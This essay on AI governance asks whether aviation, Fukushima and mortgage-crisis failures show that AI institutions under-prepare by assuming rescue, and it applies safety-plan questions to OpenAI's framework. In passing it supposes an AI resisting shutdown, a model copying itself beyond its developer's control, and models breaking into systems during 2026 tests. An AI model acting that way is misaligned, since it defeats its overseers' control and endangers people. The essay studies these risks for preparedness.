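The failures in aviation security, Japanese nuclear power and American mortgage finance might seem to predict a similar failure in AI. Set out in full, the argument would be:

1. Institutions in the three cases under-prepared because they assumed rescue.
2. AI companies and the governments that oversee them make the same assumption.
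3. The two settings are alike in the respects that matter.
4. So AI companies and governments are probably under-prepared.

This is an argument by analogy. The Effective Altruism Forum post *analogy bank for ai safety* gives the example that governments regulate cigarettes because cigarettes do more harm than good, so governments should also regulate AI if it might do the same. The conclusion follows only if AI resembles cigarettes in the ways that justify regulation; other differences between them don't affect the argument.

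### Which premise is weakest

The three cases only partly support the claim that institutions under-prepared for rare catastrophes because they assumed others would rescue them. Airlines expected help on the ground, so they did not train crews to fight hijackers. But there is little evidence that Fukushima Daiichi's owner prepared less because it expected quick repairs, and much of the evidence from mortgage finance concerns moral hazard.

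The weakest claim is that AI institutions also assume others will come to the rescue. Some executives and politicians seem to expect others to deal with the dangers, but there is hardly any evidence that they prepare less as a result. Competition explains many gaps in companies' safeguards at least as well, and a company that skimps on testing to keep up with its rivals is not doing so because it expects rescue.

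Better evidence about AI would also make the analogy less important. Suppose a company's minutes showed that it had cancelled a safety measure because it expected a government agency to shut down any dangerous model, and the agency turned out to have no power to do so. Investigators could conclude that the company was under-prepared without relying on a comparison to Fukushima. Until such evidence appears, the cases make it more plausible that a rescuer could fall short and that no one would have checked beforehand whether it could help.

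Moderate doubts about each premise also add up. Someone might give the claim about the past a 60 percent chance of being true, the claim about AI 40 percent and the claim of similarity 50 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 12 percent. The conclusion could still be true if a premise is false, because AI institutions might be under-prepared even if the three cases were poor parallels.

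### How the settings compare

Whether the settings are alike depends on what one compares.

| | The three cases | AI | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well people understand the failure | Engineers could calculate how long a reactor would last without cooling; bank analysts could estimate losses if house prices fell | Experts disagree about what a catastrophe would look like and how to test for it | Weakens the analogy, but also makes a rescuer harder to check |
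| Past failures to learn from | Scores of hijackings, several short blackouts, earlier bank rescues | Many smaller incidents, no catastrophe | Weakens the analogy, but lets a false expectation last longer |
| How fast harm spreads | From under half an hour on United 175 to years in mortgage finance | Unknown, and probably very different for different failures | More dangerous if harm spreads quickly |
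| Whether a skilled rescuer exists | Usually, though help could come too late or be useless | For ordinary cyberattacks, yes; for a system that nobody can control, perhaps not | More dangerous |
| Whether anyone can repair or pay for the loss | The government could pay creditors, but nobody could bring back the dead | In the worst cases, no | More dangerous |
| Who has legal duties | Regulators, airlines and nuclear operators had long-standing duties, with large gaps | Developers have some duties, many of them new | Unclear |

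Before Fukushima, a regulator could have compared how many hours a plant could last without power with how many hours repairs might take after a tsunami. Nobody can yet make a similar comparison for a loss of control over AI, because that failure is poorly understood. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about airworthiness standards, and that an audit can quickly go out of date as models improve. It is therefore harder to show that an AI company has prepared too little, but a company that wrongly expects rescue is also less likely to come across a figure that proves it wrong.

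Uncertainty can reduce preparation even when nobody expects to be rescued. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites laboratory games in which players had to contribute enough together to prevent a climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood what was at stake. AI companies that disagree about how dangerous their models are might underinvest in preparation for the same reason.

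The speed of a failure matters most when an institution plans to wait for help. Mengesha expects AI failures to leave less time to respond than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks have, but also mentions psychological harm that might emerge gradually among vulnerable users. A slow failure leaves more time for help to arrive, but only if someone notices it. No one prevented the mortgage crisis, even though it took years to develop.

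The lack of a skilled rescuer may be the most dangerous difference. Repair crews at Fukushima Daiichi knew how to reconnect a power line, but explosions and radiation kept them from doing it sooner. If an AI system resisted its developer's attempts to shut it down, outsiders might not know what to do even with access to the right computers.

*Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) criticises people who conclude from companies' profit motive that governments would control AI risks better, usually without checking whether officials have the expertise, information or speed to do so. This is the same mistake as counting on a rescuer without asking what it can do. But Zhang also argues that market forces will lead companies to keep making their systems safer, and that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. Users who notice that a chatbot gives better answers still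 can't see whether its maker has reduced the risk of a rare catastrophe, which by Zhang's own reasoning counts against relying on the market to reduce that risk.

The worst losses from AI could be too large for anyone to pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes the same problem in nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act limits what operators owe but not the damage an accident can do. The government could fully repay a mortgage lender's creditors, but no payment could make up for an AI disaster that killed millions of people.

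Legal duties differ less than the short history of AI law might suggest. Japan's nuclear operators had prepared for severe accidents largely voluntarily, much as American AI companies have promised to monitor their own models. Courts can also require more care than an industry customarily takes. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. This was common practice, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court could similarly find an AI developer negligent even if it had been as careful as its rivals, but only after the harm had happened.

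### Warnings and rules from older industries

Many writers use older industries to give advice about AI without claiming that the settings are alike in every way. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, searched the literature on disasters such as Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion and the 2008 financial crisis for organisational errors that also occur in AI. They published the results in July 2026 as six "unlearned lessons":

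- Organisations underestimate risk.
- Incentives favour growth over safety.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins.
- Staff hide bad news.
- Managers assume that safe components make a safe system.
- Designers push responsibility onto operators and users, which the researchers call "kick the can".

Pushing responsibility onto users is the closest of these to assumed rescue. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to take over if the automation failed. But Kroll and colleagues point out that people who only supervise a machine become complacent, which makes them poor backups. They see the same problem in hospitals, where a nurse may be blamed for missing a chatbot's mistake. A developer that trains its model less carefully because it expects the nurse to catch errors is assuming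 rescue, unless it has tested whether nurses can.

The researchers illustrated each lesson with accidents that earlier studies had linked to it. Like the three cases, this method leaves out organisations that made the same errors but avoided disaster. The six lessons mostly concern causes other than expected rescue, which fits the evidence from the three cases.

Kroll and colleagues would object to part of the argument from the cases. They reject discussions of risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future systems, because they think accidents arise from how people, machines and organisations interact. Their objection applies less to studying the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Those failures involved existing models, contractors and misconfigured equipment, so researchers can investigate them as Kroll and colleagues recommend.

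Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity to recommend liability rules for AI. They cite Juraku and Sugawara's finding that Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. To prevent this, they want AI developers to document their safety decisions and the reasons for them. They also suggest that a federal body certify developers that follow good practice, with a limit on liability as an incentive to take part. That limit would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent the largest disasters, so the scheme would work only if the certifiers were strict.

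Independent checking is another common recommendation. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues for outside oversight of AI because aviation rejects manufacturers' own assurances and finance requires independent audits. But Boeing itself certified the flight-control system at the centre of the 737 MAX crashes, and before 2008 investment banks paid most of the firms that checked their mortgages. An industry's written rules are therefore a poor guide to how independent its checkers are.

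Researchers also disagree about how closely AI rules should follow those of older industries. Kierans and colleagues distinguish three views. Some writers think AI companies can adopt existing safety systems with minor changes. Others have found that methods from aviation and medical devices reveal hazards in AI, but only work if developers keep monitoring their systems after release. Kierans and colleagues favour the third view, which is to choose a different tool for each kind of harm.

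### How analogies can mislead

An unexamined analogy can shape policy. In LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI and grouped them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. He also listed the policies each comparison tends to suggest. Calling AI a product, for example, suggests product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development.

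Maas warns that choosing one analogy hides the alternatives, though he does not want people to stop using analogies. A writer who started with a hospital that relies on a nearby fire brigade would reach a more reassuring conclusion about AI than one who started with Fukushima. His survey of analogies is not exhaustive, and it does not measure how often each one has changed a law. He cites a 2011 experiment in which describing crime as a "beast" rather than a "virus" led more people to favour tougher law enforcement. Most people favoured it under either description, so the metaphor had a limited effect.

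Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is more favourable to comparisons. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that drew lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and selected 43 publications. Critics of such work point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can provide a warning even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It would be useful to learn, for example, that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI because software is easy to copy.

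Her reply supports using the three cases to decide what to investigate, but not to predict how likely an AI failure is, because a prediction depends on the settings being similar in the ways that cause failure. Much of the work she reviewed concerns weapons and international agreements. Only one of her four groups deals with domestic safety regulation, the subject closest to Guideline 27.

A more basic objection is that aviation and nuclear power became safer by having accidents and learning from them. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that aviation rules accept some failures but the industry invests heavily in learning from each one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes one way the industry learns. The FAA has the power to punish airlines, so a separate agency, NASA, collects voluntary reports of safety problems and keeps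 the reporters anonymous.

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few work well for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report a mistake. They chose industries with strong reporting systems, so their study shows more about how to design such a system than about how much safer it makes an industry. They add that existing public databases of AI incidents often lack the information developers would need to prevent a repeat.

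Learning from accidents works only if people survive them. Suppose an industry has 200 hidden faults. Each has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident in any year, and engineers repair a fault once it has caused one. Over 50 years the industry would have about 79 accidents, and the yearly number would fall from 2 to 1.2. But if one accident in 20 were so bad that nobody could recover from it, the industry would have about a 2 percent chance of avoiding such an accident for all 50 years.

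Mengesha therefore argues that AI governance cannot develop through decades of practice, as nuclear safety did, and that institutions must agree on how to respond before the first major disaster. Reports of small incidents and near misses can still help if the faults behind them resemble those that would cause a catastrophe.

### Questions for a safety plan

The three cases do not show that AI institutions are under-prepared, but they do suggest what to ask about any plan that relies on outside help. These questions are useful whether or not AI resembles a nuclear reactor:

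1. **Who does the institution expect to step in?** The FAA expected the FBI to warn it about plots, while Guideline 27 did not identify who would restore the power.
2. **Has that party agreed, and to what exactly?** The military had agreed to follow a hijacked plane, not to stop it.
3. **What can it do, and could it still do so if others needed help too?** Hospitals' transport contracts failed when several facilities called the same companies.
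4. **How soon could it help, and how long can the institution last without it?** At Fukushima Daiichi, core damage began after about 3 hours, and grid power took about a week to reach even temporary switchgear at the plant.
5. **When did anyone last test the arrangement, and under what conditions?** A test might have revealed that the sockets on Fukushima's reserve power line did not match.
6. **What has the institution left undone because it expects this help?** Without an answer, nobody can tell a sensible division of labour from assumed rescue.

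A company could answer all of these on paper without checking anything. In 1992 Japanese regulators asked utilities to explain why they need not plan for long blackouts, and the utilities did. Kroll and colleagues similarly warn that documents can become a ritual. They recommend exercises such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. A team could also imagine that it called for help and none came, and list possible reasons for that.

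Mengesha proposes a public registry that would make it easier to check whether organisations' plans fit together. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what would prompt them to act. Suppose an AI company's plan relies on a cloud provider to cut off a runaway model within an hour, but the provider's plan requires a court order first. The registry's staff would see the conflict before an emergency. Nobody has tried this, and companies may resist revealing their plans or paying to keep emergency staff on standby.

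### Applying the questions to OpenAI

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" risk levels that trigger stricter safeguards. Mengesha reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all firmly commit in their policies to halt or withhold a release if the required safeguards are missing. OpenAI's policy also specifies who makes that decision.

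The table applies the six questions to the framework's April 2025 version, along with OpenAI's later agreements with outside evaluators.

| Question | Before a release | After a failure that spreads beyond OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who steps in? | OpenAI's own staff and decision-makers, and some outside evaluators | Unclear, because the framework has no explicit response plan for several such cases |
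| Has that party agreed? | Yes | No agreement appears in the framework |
| What can it do? | Staff can withhold a model; evaluators can look for faults | Unclear |
| How soon? | Before the model goes out, if the tests find the danger | No timetable for the missing cases |
| When did anyone last test it? | OpenAI shelved a planned release in 2026 because of safety tests | The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unplanned test |
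| What has OpenAI left undone because it expects help? | No known example | No known example |

The missing cases include a model that copies itself out of the company's control but cannot improve itself further, and a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. Mengesha thinks the companies' policies implicitly assume that prevention will succeed. If so, OpenAI's framework is not an example of assumed rescue, because a company that expects to prevent every failure is not counting on others to fix one. OpenAI may also have unpublished emergency plans, so the blanks in the table are questions to ask the company and don't show that it has no answers.

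The questions would be most useful if OpenAI considered relaxing its safeguards because a rival had released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Two poorly protected models could fail in the same week, and the same government agencies and security firms might have to deal with both. OpenAI could first ask those organisations whether they have enough people to handle two failures at once.
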